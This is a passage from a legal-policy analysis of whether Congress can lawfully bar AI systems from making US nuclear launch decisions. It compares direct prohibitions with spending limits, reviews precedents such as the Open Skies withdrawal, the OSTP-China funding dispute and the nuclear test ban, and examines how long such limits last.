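The strength of the President's argument depends on what Congress forbids. A ban on buying an AI launch system would be the easiest law to defend, because even senators who doubted Congress's power over nuclear use have accepted its power over procurement. Fulbright's 1972 amendment would have required Congress's approval before a President used nuclear weapons, except in response to a nuclear attack or an irrevocable launch. Senator Jacob Javits questioned the amendment on constitutional grounds, but told his colleagues that "we can prevent a weapon from going to the arsenal." To defeat a procurement ban, an administration would have to argue that Congress must give the President a particular system, and almost nothing in the Constitution supports that. In practice, though, the Pentagon might get around the ban by converting software it had bought for another purpose.

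A ban on using AI to make the launch decision would close that gap but would be harder to defend. Javits thought that once a weapon was in the arsenal, it might be up to the President to decide "whether, when, or how" to use it, and an AI ban would restrict the "how." Supporters would reply, as the law professor Stephen Carter did in the 1980s, that Congress's power to create military forces would mean little if it could not attach limits to them.

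The ban on use should survive in most circumstances, because it leaves the choice to launch with the President. A court might make an exception for retaliation after an attack that killed the leadership, but that would not justify striking down the rule for every other case.

A ban on any launch without Congress's consent would be the hardest to defend. It would take the decision itself away from the President, and Congress could not meet and vote in the few minutes a President might have. The ban would probably be unconstitutional at least as applied to retaliation, since the President's power to repel an attack does not depend on prior approval. Fulbright's amendment made an exception for retaliation, as did Lieu and Markey's 2017 bill on first use. Even so, Senator John Cooper objected that no statute could deny the President the power to protect the country's existence, and the Senate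 rejected the amendment 68 to 10.

A law that limited only first use would have a much better chance, because its supporters could argue that starting a nuclear war means entering a new kind of war, a decision that belongs to Congress. Mulligan considered a bill of that kind and found no clear answer. His uncertainty should not extend to an AI ban, which would interfere far less with the President's choice. The claim of unlimited command power applies against both kinds of law, but a court could reject Fulbright's approach and still uphold an AI ban.

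### Objections at the signing desk

Presidents usually assert exclusive powers in documents that no court reviews. The most common is the signing statement, a written comment that the President issues when signing a bill, often to identify sections the administration considers unconstitutional. The President uses it to tell officials how to apply the law and to preserve the objection for a later dispute, but it cannot repeal any part of the law.

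When Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025, he objected to two of its funding limits in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025). Section 1635 withholds money until the administration realigns certain units responsible for nuclear weapons platforms, delivery systems and communications, and notifies Congress. Section 1638 withholds money from the office of the Secretary of the Air Force until Congress is told that certain authorities have been delegated. Trump wrote that he would treat both in a way consistent with his "exclusive constitutional authorities as Commander in Chief." The AI policy statement is a different section 1638, in the previous year's act.

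Trump thus claimed an exclusive power over how the Pentagon organizes its nuclear units, a much more ordinary subject for legislation than a launch. An administration that objected to that could easily object to an AI ban. Elsewhere in the statement he complained of limits on the personnel and materiel he considered "necessary or advisable for the successful conduct of military missions." The 1996 OLC opinion, written under a Democratic President, made the same claim in nearly the same words.

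An administration can promise to treat a section as "consistent with" the President's powers and still comply with it in full. Presidents also raise objections like this so routinely that another would be weak evidence that a President meant to build an automated launch system.

Biden (2024), in *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 5009*, objected to many parts of the fiscal 2025 act but did not mention section 1638, its policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban could cite his silence as a sign that the executive branch saw no constitutional problem. The silence is weak evidence, because he had no reason to object to a section that binds nobody and matched his own policy. A section ordering that the Secretary "may not use" AI for a launch decision would be a better test.

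The administration can also object before a bill passes, while Congress can still change the wording. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told senators in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) that the administration had "significant policy and constitutional concerns" with their version of the fiscal 2026 act. If the fiscal 2027 act includes an AI ban, its negotiators would benefit from learning the administration's objections before the vote, since a narrow dispute over retaliation would be easier to settle in the text than in a later confrontation.

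### The Open Skies withdrawal

In 2020 the Trump administration acted against a statute it had objected to. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Members of Congress feared that Trump would withdraw, and the House first proposed to bar spending on withdrawal unless the Secretaries of State and Defense certified that certain conditions were met. The Justice Department objected that this would intrude on an exclusive presidential power. Congress then enacted a milder rule in section 1234(a) of the fiscal 2020 NDAA. It required the two secretaries to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, and to confirm that leaving was in the national interest and that the other treaty members had been consulted.

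In his December 2019 signing statement, Trump promised to follow the section only where feasible and consistent with his exclusive authority over foreign relations. In May 2020 OLC advised that he could ignore the waiting period. On 22 May the secretaries told Congress that the United States was withdrawing, and Trump had the formal notice sent at once. The secretaries provided the two confirmations Congress had asked for, so the administration disregarded only the waiting period.

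The withdrawal took effect on 22 November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*, a brief on the dispute, OLC published its full opinion in December, too late to save the treaty. Members of Congress had known since May that the administration considered the waiting period unconstitutional, but they did not get the detailed reasoning until December.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) rests on the President's authority to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. The office relied on *Zivotofsky* and reasoned that leaving a treaty, like recognizing a country, requires the nation to speak with one voice. It also found no earlier statute that had forbidden or delayed a President's withdrawal from a treaty, and treated the lack of precedent as a sign that the notice requirement was invalid.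 An administration could make the same argument about an AI ban, since Congress has never limited how a President decides on a launch.

Other parts of the opinion would help Congress. The office emphasized that section 1234(a) did not involve a conflict with any congressional regulation of war. An AI ban would be such a regulation, and would rest on Congress's express power to make rules for the armed forces. The office therefore could not simply apply its reasoning about withdrawal to a launch and reach the same conclusion.

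The opinion also bears on whether a ban addressed to the Secretary of Defense binds the President. Section 1234(a) gave duties to two secretaries without mentioning the President, and the Coons–Reed ban likewise addresses only the Secretary of Defense. Reading the section as a duty on the secretaries alone would have avoided the constitutional problem, but OLC rejected that reading because a President must ensure that subordinates obey the law. By the same logic, a President could not escape the Coons–Reed ban by claiming to be the one using the AI. But that reasoning also turns a rule for the Secretary into a restriction on the President, which makes it easier for OLC to call the rule unconstitutional.

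*Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) argues that the President should not have exclusive authority to end treaties in all cases. Congress acted on a similar view that year by barring the President from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* calls this the first law to forbid a President from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty the Senate had approved, and notes its tension with OLC's 2020 Open Skies opinion. Jack Goldsmith, who once led OLC, predicted in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* that the office would use that opinion's reasoning to advise Trump that he could leave NATO anyway.

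## Whether a spending ban is legally stronger than a direct prohibition

A ban on spending for AI launch decisions is stronger than a direct prohibition mainly in how it is enforced, because nobody may spend public money without an appropriation. The Supreme Court and the executive branch have both treated an unconstitutional rule as no more valid when Congress attaches it to funding. A President who claims that a direct prohibition invades the command power could therefore raise the same objection to a spending ban.

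### The greater power and the lesser

The argument for a spending ban starts from Congress's power to withhold money entirely. Congress may refuse to fund a missile or an agency. A President who receives money with conditions is better off than one who receives none, so the power to refuse money should include the power to attach conditions to it. On this reasoning, Congress may fund NC3 on condition that none of the money goes to a system that makes launch decisions.

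The first step, that Congress has no legal duty to fund what a President wants, is well established. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to provide the money for a treaty with Britain that the President and Senate had already approved. The House eventually provided it, but first passed a resolution claiming the right to decide for itself. In *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers*, Price (2018), a law professor who earlier worked at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes from this episode and later practice that Congress has no such duty.

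The argument is weaker when it moves from refusing money to attaching conditions. Attorney General William Mitchell wrote in 1933 that Congress may put conditions on an appropriation unless they "require operation of the Government in a way forbidden by the Constitution." Without that limit, Congress could make the executive branch's funding depend on the President promising never to veto a bill. Congress could likewise stop paying for the Supreme Court's law clerks, but it could not pay for them on condition that the justices decide a case a certain way, because Congress would then be deciding the case.

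Executive branch lawyers have applied this reasoning to the military since 1860. That year the Attorney General advised that Congress could not condition military funding on a particular officer performing particular duties. He wrote that the President could treat such a condition "as if the paper on which it is written were blank." The condition resembled an AI ban, since both concern who does a military job. Price doubts the Attorney General was right about the command power, because Congress may well be able to assign duties to particular officers. If Price is correct, the condition was valid, but Congress could also have imposed the same requirement directly.

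### A funding limit that the Supreme Court struck down

In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the view that a dispute over an appropriation is a political matter on which Congress has the final say. Section 304 of a 1943 emergency spending act barred paying three named federal employees, whom Congress considered disloyal, after 15 November 1943 unless the President reappointed them with the Senate's consent. They could still be paid for jury duty or military service. Because the ban covered both existing and future appropriations, it in effect shut the three out of other government work.

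According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the agencies that employed them wanted to keep them and had protested. Congress sent its own lawyer to argue the case. The Court held that section 304 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Justice Hugo Black wrote that punishing them by cutting off their pay was "no less galling or effective" than punishing them through a criminal statute.

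Justice Felix Frankfurter, in a separate opinion in *United States v. Lovett*, read the clause more narrowly. He thought it stopped the ordinary payment of salaries but left the government owing the three employees for their work, a debt they could still collect in court. Only one other justice joined him, but his reading points to a possible weakness of funding limits, since a court may find that Congress blocked a payment without making the underlying work unlawful.

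*United States v. Klein* (1871) is closer to the AI question than *Lovett*, which protected individuals rather than the President. The Court disregarded a condition on money for paying certain court judgments because it understood the condition to deny effect to presidential pardons. Price calls the decision "famously opaque", but it shows that a funding condition can fail because it intrudes on a President's power.

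Neither case would help a President prove that an AI ban is such an intrusion. The Constitution expressly forbids bills of attainder, and the pardon power plainly belongs to the President, but who controls how launch decisions are made is disputed. A President would have to win that dispute whether Congress used a spending ban or a direct prohibition.

### Stith, Sidak and Price

Two scholars took opposite positions after the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which Reagan administration officials got around a ban on funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Kate Stith argued in *Congress' Power of the Purse* (1988) that money the government receives from any source is public money, which officials may not spend without an appropriation. She accepted that Congress could abuse this power, and thought it would violate the Constitution if, for example, it refused to pay for the President to receive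 ambassadors. But even then, she argued, the President could not spend money without an appropriation and would have to seek a political remedy.

Sidak (1989), in *The President's Power of the Purse*, complained that Congress had learned to intimidate the executive branch by repeating that "no funds shall be spent". He argued that the President has an implied power to incur claims against the Treasury when that is the minimum necessary to carry out constitutional duties. According to Price, Sidak largely let the President decide what was necessary, and his theory would allow even substantial military spending that Congress had refused.

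Under Stith's theory, a funding limit on AI launch systems would bind the Pentagon even if it were unconstitutional. Under Sidak's theory, a President who thought the country's defense required an automated response could order the system and leave Congress to pay for it. Sidak goes too far, because he has to read "Appropriations made by Law" as including the President's own authorization, and Price points out that the Constitution generally uses "by Law" to mean an act of Congress. Stith goes too far in the other direction, because a President would have to obey even a funding condition that took over the pardon power, which is hard to reconcile with *Klein*.

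Price's answer depends on whether the President needs money to use the power. A President with no staff could still veto bills and sign pardons, so Congress cannot control those powers through funding. Price puts law enforcement and the use of military force among the powers that exist only because Congress pays for them, and he would let Congress place almost any limit on those.

Price applies the test to nuclear weapons and writes that Congress could deny the President resources for "any use of nuclear weapons at all without advance legislative approval." A court would probably not accept a limit that broad, at least where a President was retaliating. Defending a ban on AI launch decisions requires only a small part of Price's argument.

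### Applying Price's test to an AI launch system

A President could not create an automated launch system alone. Developers would have to write and test the software, contractors to connect it to sensors and missiles, and the armed forces to staff and maintain it. Congress pays for all of this, so by Price's test it may refuse to pay for a system that makes launch decisions.

The same test is harder to apply to orders. Price counts supervising the military, including giving officers lawful commands, among the powers that need no money. Suppose the Pentagon had already bought software to assess attacks, and a President told commanders by telephone to treat its output as an order to fire. The President's lawyers would call this supervision, and Congress's lawyers would reply that the software, crews and missiles all depend on appropriations. Congress has the better argument because the instruction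 could not be carried out without them, but the dispute would not arise if nobody had built the software.

Decision support is an even harder case because it resembles advice. Price thinks Congress has broad power to decide which advisers to fund, but may not use money to manipulate a particular judgment that belongs to the President. He would probably accept a general limit on AI advice in nuclear command, control, and communications, but probably not a clause that funded software able to recommend waiting and denied funds to software able to recommend a strike.

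Price would excuse a President from a military funding limit in a genuine emergency that Congress could not reasonably have anticipated. That exception would be of little use here, because Congress would already know of the danger when it legislated. Supporters of an American "dead hand" have argued publicly since 2019 that an attack might leave no one able to respond.

He also relies on past Presidents' compliance with limits they disliked. In 1990 Congress barred the use of defense funds to keep more than 261,855 troops permanently ashore in European NATO countries, though it let the President waive the limit up to a higher ceiling. President George H.W. Bush objected on constitutional grounds. A year later the Pentagon reported 264,903 troops in NATO countries, or 261,531 without those in Greenland and Iceland, and the total fell to 187,378 the year after. Bush seems to have complied.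 But the Cold War was ending and he had his own reasons to bring troops home, so the episode is weak evidence of what a President would do about a weapon system he badly wanted.

*Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026) applies the distinction to private help, arguing that Presidents may seek outside assistance with vetoes and pardons but may not use outside resources to escape legal limits on military force. If that is right, a technology company could not free a President from an AI funding limit by building the system at its own expense.

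Price best supports the view that a funding limit is constitutionally stronger than a command. He argues that Congress can use temporary spending conditions to do some things it might not be able to do by ordinary legislation, such as requiring troops to stay in a particular country. Executive branch lawyers disagree, and they acted on their view in 2011.

### The science office and China

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on science. It also coordinates the American side of scientific cooperation with China under a 1979 agreement. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the office, wrote section 1340 of a 2011 spending act to stop that coordination. The act became law on 15 April.

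The clause left less room for interpretation than most funding limits do. It barred the science office and the space agency NASA from using the act's funds to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any bilateral policy, program or contract to cooperate "in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company," unless a later law specifically authorized it.

Three weeks later the office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister in Washington to discuss Chinese rules on procurement and intellectual property. His office then hosted a dinner for Chinese officials and joined two days of wider economic talks. The office put the total cost at $3,500, including the dinner and the time of nine employees (Armstrong 2011, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*).

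Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* reported Holdren's later testimony that the Justice Department had advised him to defy the clause. That September, OLC reasoned in the Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) that the President alone conducts diplomacy and so has "absolute discretion" to choose who takes part. It concluded that Congress could not keep Holdren out of the talks or bar the office from using its general funds for the related preparation, travel and meals. OLC added that section 1340 was an appropriations restriction rather than a direct prohibition, but that this "does not affect our analysis."

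OLC treated only part of the clause as void. In its view, Congress could still refuse to pay for work that was not diplomatic, such as a conference where American businesses discussed how to meet energy targets agreed with China. OLC also assumed that the office had money for staff and meetings apart from the restriction, which would matter a great deal for a weapon system.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the legislative-branch auditor that decides whether agencies have broken spending law, reached the opposite conclusion in October. GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) found that the meetings violated section 1340 and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not provided or has barred them from using for a given purpose. The science office did not deny doing what the clause prohibited. GAO refused to consider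 whether the clause was constitutional because it considers that a matter for the courts, and it knew of no court that had reviewed the clause.

Wolf then asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account," according to SpaceNews, although the department's lawyers had approved the meetings. Physics Today reported that the office might lose a large part of its budget over the talks. Congress repeated the restriction in later spending acts, including the one for fiscal 2016. Price cites the office's description of its contacts with China as evidence that those contacts continued despite the restriction.

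Price defends the administration on narrower grounds than OLC did. The 1979 agreement had already made the science office the contact for China, so barring its director arguably denied the President the most suitable official for these talks. But Price thinks Congress may generally keep officials who are not diplomats out of diplomacy. The administration followed OLC's argument, which gives a President much more freedom than Price's.

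### The same clause in nuclear command

Congress could copy section 1340 and bar the Pentagon from using any funds to develop, design or operate an AI system that makes launch decisions. An OLC lawyer who wanted to reject the clause could cite OLC's 1996 advice on placing American troops under United Nations command, which the 2011 opinion quotes in a footnote. In that advice, OLC called it "immaterial" that Congress had used a condition on an appropriation instead of a direct mandate.

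The rest of the 2011 argument is harder to apply to nuclear launch decisions. Presidents have openly disregarded limits on diplomacy for a century, and Price accepts that this practice may have given them a power that the constitutional text does not clearly grant. He finds no such practice for military force. OLC acknowledged in 2011 that Congress has significant powers over "questions of war and neutrality". A lawyer relying on the 2011 argument would have to show that choosing a machine to decide on a launch is more like choosing an envoy than equipping an army.

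The most important difference is that when OLC disregards a condition, it frees money Congress has already provided for a broader purpose, but it does not create an appropriation. Holdren's office could pay for a dinner and some staff time from its ordinary budget. If Congress funded NC3 project by project and left out an AI launch system, OLC would have no condition to disregard, and the administration would need something like Sidak's theory to pay for the system.

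If Congress gave the Pentagon a large sum for nuclear command, control and communications software but barred spending it on launch decisions, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could treat the restriction as void and leave the Pentagon with the money. Congress would be safer withholding the money, but much of the software for an automated launch would also be useful for missile warning and communications, and Congress can hardly withhold money for missile warning. It is therefore more likely to provide the money with a restriction attached.

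### What the funding form adds

A funding limit subjects a proposed AI system to the laws that govern federal spending. Agencies may use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress specified, and they generally have to deposit in the Treasury any money they receive from other sources. The Antideficiency Act holds individual officials responsible for unlawful spending, in some cases under criminal law. A direct prohibition does not automatically trigger these rules and penalties.

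GAO's 2011 finding depended on the clause restricting funds. Section 1340 left no funds available for the meetings, so any spending on them exceeded the amount available. The Coons–Reed ban forbids the Secretary of Defense to use AI for a launch decision but doesn't mention funds, so GAO would need a further argument to find a spending violation. A funding limit can also apply to equipment the Pentagon already owns, because the Pentagon would have to pay people to operate an automated launch system. The science office's $3,500 included staff time.

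Congress also benefits because GAO does not rule on constitutional objections. Wolf asked for an opinion the day after the last meeting, and five months later GAO publicly found a violation without Wolf first having to win the argument about presidential power. Agencies must report Antideficiency Act violations to the President and Congress. An official asked to sign a contract for a forbidden launch system would have to decide whether OLC's assurance was enough protection, knowing that a later administration might withdraw it. Holdren relied on such an assurance for a few meetings, but a contracting officer might be more cautious about a large weapons program.

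These spending rules are enforced mostly inside the government. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes spending law as often exempt from judicial review, although disputes over President Trump's challenges to Congress's control of spending have led lower courts to abandon their hands-off approach. More lawsuits could make a funding limit easier to enforce, but they would also give judges more chances to rule on the President's constitutional objections.

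Rewriting a prohibition as a funding limit does not remove those objections. If only the President may choose how launch decisions are made, Lieu's 2023 spending ban is as vulnerable as the Senate committee's 2026 prohibition, unless a court accepts Price's theory. If Congress may regulate that choice, both are valid, and the spending ban gives GAO and the officials who handle the money a clearer reason to object.

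## How long a funding limit lasts

A spending ban helps GAO and the officials who handle the money only while it is in force, and many funding limits expire within a year. Congress can write one that lasts indefinitely, but a later Congress can always pass a law repealing it. How well a limit holds against a hostile President depends largely on whether the President must persuade Congress to repeal it or can wait for Congress to let it expire.

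### Words that make a limit permanent

A limit in an appropriations act normally ends on 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year. Because Congress passes each of these acts for a particular year, GAO (1997) presumes that everything in one applies only to that year. Congress can make permanent law in an appropriations act, as the Supreme Court recognized in 1940, but it has to make that intention clear. GAO looks mainly for "words of futurity", such as "hereafter".

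A few words can make a funding limit permanent. GAO's *Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2007) concerned a clause in a 2006 spending act that stopped the bureau from disclosing records of traced guns to most people outside law enforcement. The clause covered money appropriated under "this or any other Act with respect to any fiscal year." GAO had long read "this or any other Act", standing alone, as covering only appropriations acts for the same fiscal year, but the added words "with respect to any fiscal year" made the clause permanent. Congress had put similar language in the bureau's spending acts every year since 2003. GAO took this repetition as a sign of how much Congress cared about the rule, not as evidence that each version was about to expire. The bureau agreed that the clause was permanent.

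By this test, a clause barring the use of funds "in this Act" for AI launch decisions would last one year. The limit in Lieu's 2023 bill, which covered money for any fiscal year, would have lasted until Congress repealed it.

When Congress has not passed new appropriations by 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap law (a continuing resolution) that extends funding on the old terms. The one for fiscal 2007 lasted the whole year and expressly continued the "limitations" in the previous Justice Department act, so the gun-records clause would have stayed in force that year even if it had been temporary.

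A provision in an authorization act, such as the NDAA, is permanent unless its text limits it to a period, but Congress often applies NDAA funding limits to only one year's money. Congress tends to finish the NDAA late, and stopgap laws normally carry forward the conditions in appropriations acts but not those in the last NDAA, so a yearly NDAA limit can leave a gap every autumn. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, 11 weeks into the fiscal year. Stopgap laws usually also forbid the Pentagon to start new programs. That would slow the purchase of an automated launch system but would not clearly stop officers from using software they already had.

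A law can be permanent even if Congress doesn't codify it, meaning write it into the US Code. The gun-records clause was permanent although Congress had put it in a paragraph of a spending act. Codifying a rule adds no legal force, but it makes the rule easier for officials to find and makes them less likely to think it has expired.

### Three versions of an AI rule, and the votes each needs

Suppose Congress enacts a rule against AI launch decisions, and a President who takes office in January 2029 wants to end it. Suppose also that the President's party holds 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and that its members vote together.

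The President's allies can end a yearly funding limit just by leaving it out of the next defense bill. A limit on fiscal 2029 money would not apply to fiscal 2030 money, so the Pentagon could begin spending on the system in October 2029. No member would have to vote to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Supporters could propose an amendment to restore the limit, but they would lose in both chambers.

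Supporters of a funding limit would have to pass it again every year, which would be difficult even if they controlled Congress. They would need a majority in the House, which is 218 if every member votes, and 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If the President vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance.

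If the rule is codified, the President has to persuade Congress to repeal it. With 53 seats in the Senate, the President's party would need seven more votes to end debate, and 41 senators could keep the rule in force by refusing to end it. Repealing a codified funding limit takes the same votes as repealing a codified direct prohibition, though the two stop different things.

| | Yearly funding limit | Codified funding limit | Codified direct prohibition |
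|---|---|---|---|
| How it ends | Congress does not renew it | Congress repeals it | Congress repeals it |
| What a President who opposes it needs | A House majority, 41 senators, or a veto that Congress cannot override | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 218 representatives and 60 senators |
| What its defenders need | 218 representatives, 60 senators and a signature every year, or 290 and 67 over a veto | A House majority or 41 senators to block repeal | A House majority or 41 senators to block repeal |
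| What it forbids | Spending one year's money on the system | Spending any year's federal money on it | The conduct, whatever money pays for it |

In practice, a yearly limit is one clause in a defense bill of about 3,000 pages, and a President who vetoed the bill to kill the clause would also block military pay raises and much else. Members often support these bills by margins large enough to override a veto. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20. When Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act in December 2020, both chambers overrode him. But members who vote for a defense bill the President supports may not vote for it again after a veto, and negotiators may drop a disputed clause to avoid one.

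A yearly limit also depends on the whole bill passing again, and even the limit's sponsors may vote against that bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, including the ban on AI launch decisions, by 18 to 9. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*, the nine opponents included Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly, who had all proposed limits on military AI.

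A codified rule is vulnerable because a President's allies could put its repeal in a defense bill that most senators want. The 41 senators who could block the repeal would then have to hold up the entire bill. A majority can also change the 60-vote threshold, which is only a Senate rule.

Some budget bills avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold through a procedure called reconciliation. Its rules bar provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, so they would probably exclude a plain repeal of the AI ban, but they might allow money for an automated launch system. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that Congress used reconciliation in July 2025 to give the Pentagon $2 billion for a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the Navy. The Senate passed that package only with the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. Because the Coons–Reed ban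 yields to other statutes, an administration could argue that a similar provision funding an AI system permitted the system's use.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on 3 January 2027, while Trump remains President until January 2029. If the fiscal 2027 NDAA codifies the AI ban, the new majorities can protect it for two years by declining to repeal it. If the act contains only a yearly limit, they will have to renew it in the fiscal 2028 and 2029 acts, each time with 60 Senate votes and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If negotiators drop the ban from the fiscal 2027 act, the new majorities will need the same support to enact one.

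### The ban on nuclear tests

Congress has limited nuclear weapons programs in these ways for decades. Its best-known limit began as an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell to a 1992 spending act. It bars the United States from conducting underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date," in which case the prohibition "is lifted." The rule was plainly permanent even though Congress put it in an appropriations act, because a rule that takes effect four years later can hardly be meant for one fiscal year.

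The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, but the statutory ban probably stopped being the reason long ago. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. By its literal terms, the ban ended with the first of those tests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that each President since has continued the moratorium as policy. In 2024, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test. The moratorium has therefore lasted mostly because Presidents had little reason to end it.

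Trump cast doubt on that policy on 30 October 2025, when he announced he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* judged a return to explosive tests unlikely soon, for technical and political reasons. Three days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said Trump meant "non-critical tests", which the Arms Control Association took to mean experiments that produce no nuclear explosion.

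In February 2026, State Department official Thomas DiNanno said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's explanation. Schneider (2026) quotes him in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a paper defending the order. If "equal" means equal to those tests, the order would cover at least very small nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association complained in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* that neither the White House nor NNSA had clarified which tests Trump had in mind.

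The government has announced no nuclear explosive test since. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) reported an underground experiment in Nevada that used chemical explosives and was meant to help detect other countries' low-yield nuclear tests.

Congress re-enacted the test provision seven weeks after Trump's announcement, though apparently not in response to it. Section 3111 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA moved a large body of nuclear weapons law, including the test provision, from title 50 of the US Code to title 10. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would authorize new tests because North Korea's tests had met the condition for lifting the ban. That is a fair reading of the provision, but its wording had been in the law since 1992.

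Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), any foreign test after September 1996 still lifts the ban, so the tests that lifted it before would lift it again after the re-enactment. Someone could still argue that the re-enactment revived the ban, because Congress would not bother to re-enact a provision with no effect. Trump objected to section 3111 when he signed the act, but only to its requirements for reports, budget requests and legislative proposals.

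The other half of the provision does limit funding. In 1993 Congress barred using money from that year's defense act "or any other Act for any fiscal year" to maintain the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This limit, close in form to the one Lieu chose for AI, has been in force for more than 30 years. But the United States has belonged since 1963 to a treaty that forbids atmospheric tests, so no President has had much reason to challenge the limit.

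The underground test ban shows how badly an exception can weaken a permanent rule. It makes an exception for foreign tests but has no procedure for deciding whether one has taken place. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* covers the speech in which DiNanno accused China of conducting explosive tests, a claim outsiders could not easily check. Members who fear falling behind Russia or China might want an AI ban to lapse if another country automated its launch decisions, but the American rule would then depend on what other governments did in secret. A President might also claim that the condition had been met without publishing the evidence.

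The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress amend the statute so that a President could resume testing only for technical reasons. The current statute requires no technical reason once the ban ends.

Practical obstacles have also protected the testing moratorium, but they would not protect an AI ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a President's decision. Much of that time would go to meeting safety and environmental rules, though NNSA's plans assume that a President could waive such rules in a national emergency. Congress would probably have time to respond. If the Pentagon already had software that assessed attacks and prepared launch messages, officials might need much less time to let it act without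 a person.

### The ban on low-yield weapon research

In 1993, Congress barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Supporters feared that smaller weapons would make nuclear war easier to start. The law prohibited the work directly and had no end date, so it should have been hard to repeal, given the votes required.

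The 1993 Spratt-Furse ban on research and development of new low-yield nuclear weapons lasted ten years. President George W. Bush's administration wanted to study such weapons, and the Republican-controlled Congress repealed the ban in the fiscal 2004 National Defense Authorization Act, which became law on 24 November 2003.

Opponents kept part of the earlier limit. Its replacement, preserved in a note in the U.S. Code, let research go ahead but forbade the Energy Secretary to begin engineering development of a low-yield weapon "unless specifically authorized by Congress." That requirement lasted until August 2018, when Congress weakened it during Trump's first term. The amended wording, also in the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary begin development after specifically requesting money for it. By early 2020 the Navy had deployed a low-yield warhead on its submarines.

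The ban's repeal is the best evidence that permanent wording cannot keep a rule in force when the President and Congress both want the weapon. But because of the ban, the Bush administration had to argue publicly for small nuclear weapons and win a vote. If the ban had been a yearly limit, a friendly majority could have let it lapse with much less attention.

### The floor of 400 land-based missiles

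Congress has treated its limit on cutting intercontinental ballistic missiles very differently. Starting with the fiscal 2017 act, every NDAA included a clause to stop the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400, and the fiscal 2026 act made that number permanent. Section 1632(a) of the 2026 act added a subsection to title 10 that requires the Air Force to keep at least 400 missiles operationally available and to spread its missiles across at least 450 launch facilities, with no fewer than 150 at each of three bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota.

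Both chambers had proposed to renew the yearly funding limit. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025), the negotiators kept that limit and put the minimum numbers into title 10, so Congress no longer has to repeat them each year. The office of Senator Deb Fischer, whose state of Nebraska has some of the missile silos, lists this among the act's achievements in *NDAA Wins*.

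The limit on lowering the missiles' alert level did not become permanent in the same way. Section 1632(b) bars the Pentagon from using fiscal 2026 money to reduce the missiles' "responsiveness or alert level", or to prepare to do so. It adds that the department "may not otherwise take any action" to that end, according to the text reproduced in the Association of Air Force Missileers' *NDAA 2026* (2025). The added words cover conduct as well as money and mention no year, so someone could argue that they remain in force after fiscal 2026.

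That argument probably goes too far. The heading describes the paragraph as a limit on certain funds, and the House Armed Services Committee described the House version as a restriction on fiscal 2026 money. Members of Congress also seem to think the protection needs renewing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* of the House committee's fiscal 2027 bill lists another ban on lowering alert levels, and the Senate committee's bill also contains one. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, so it was unclear whether the yearly limit covered new money spent after 30 September.

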